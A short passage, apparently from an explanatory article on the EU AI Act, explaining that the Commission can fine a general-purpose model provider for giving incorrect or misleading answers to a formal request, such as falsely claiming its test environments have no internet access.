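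The Act also lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. If either company said in such a reply that its test environments have no route to the internet, and that was untrue, it could be fined even if it had never told its customers the same thing.
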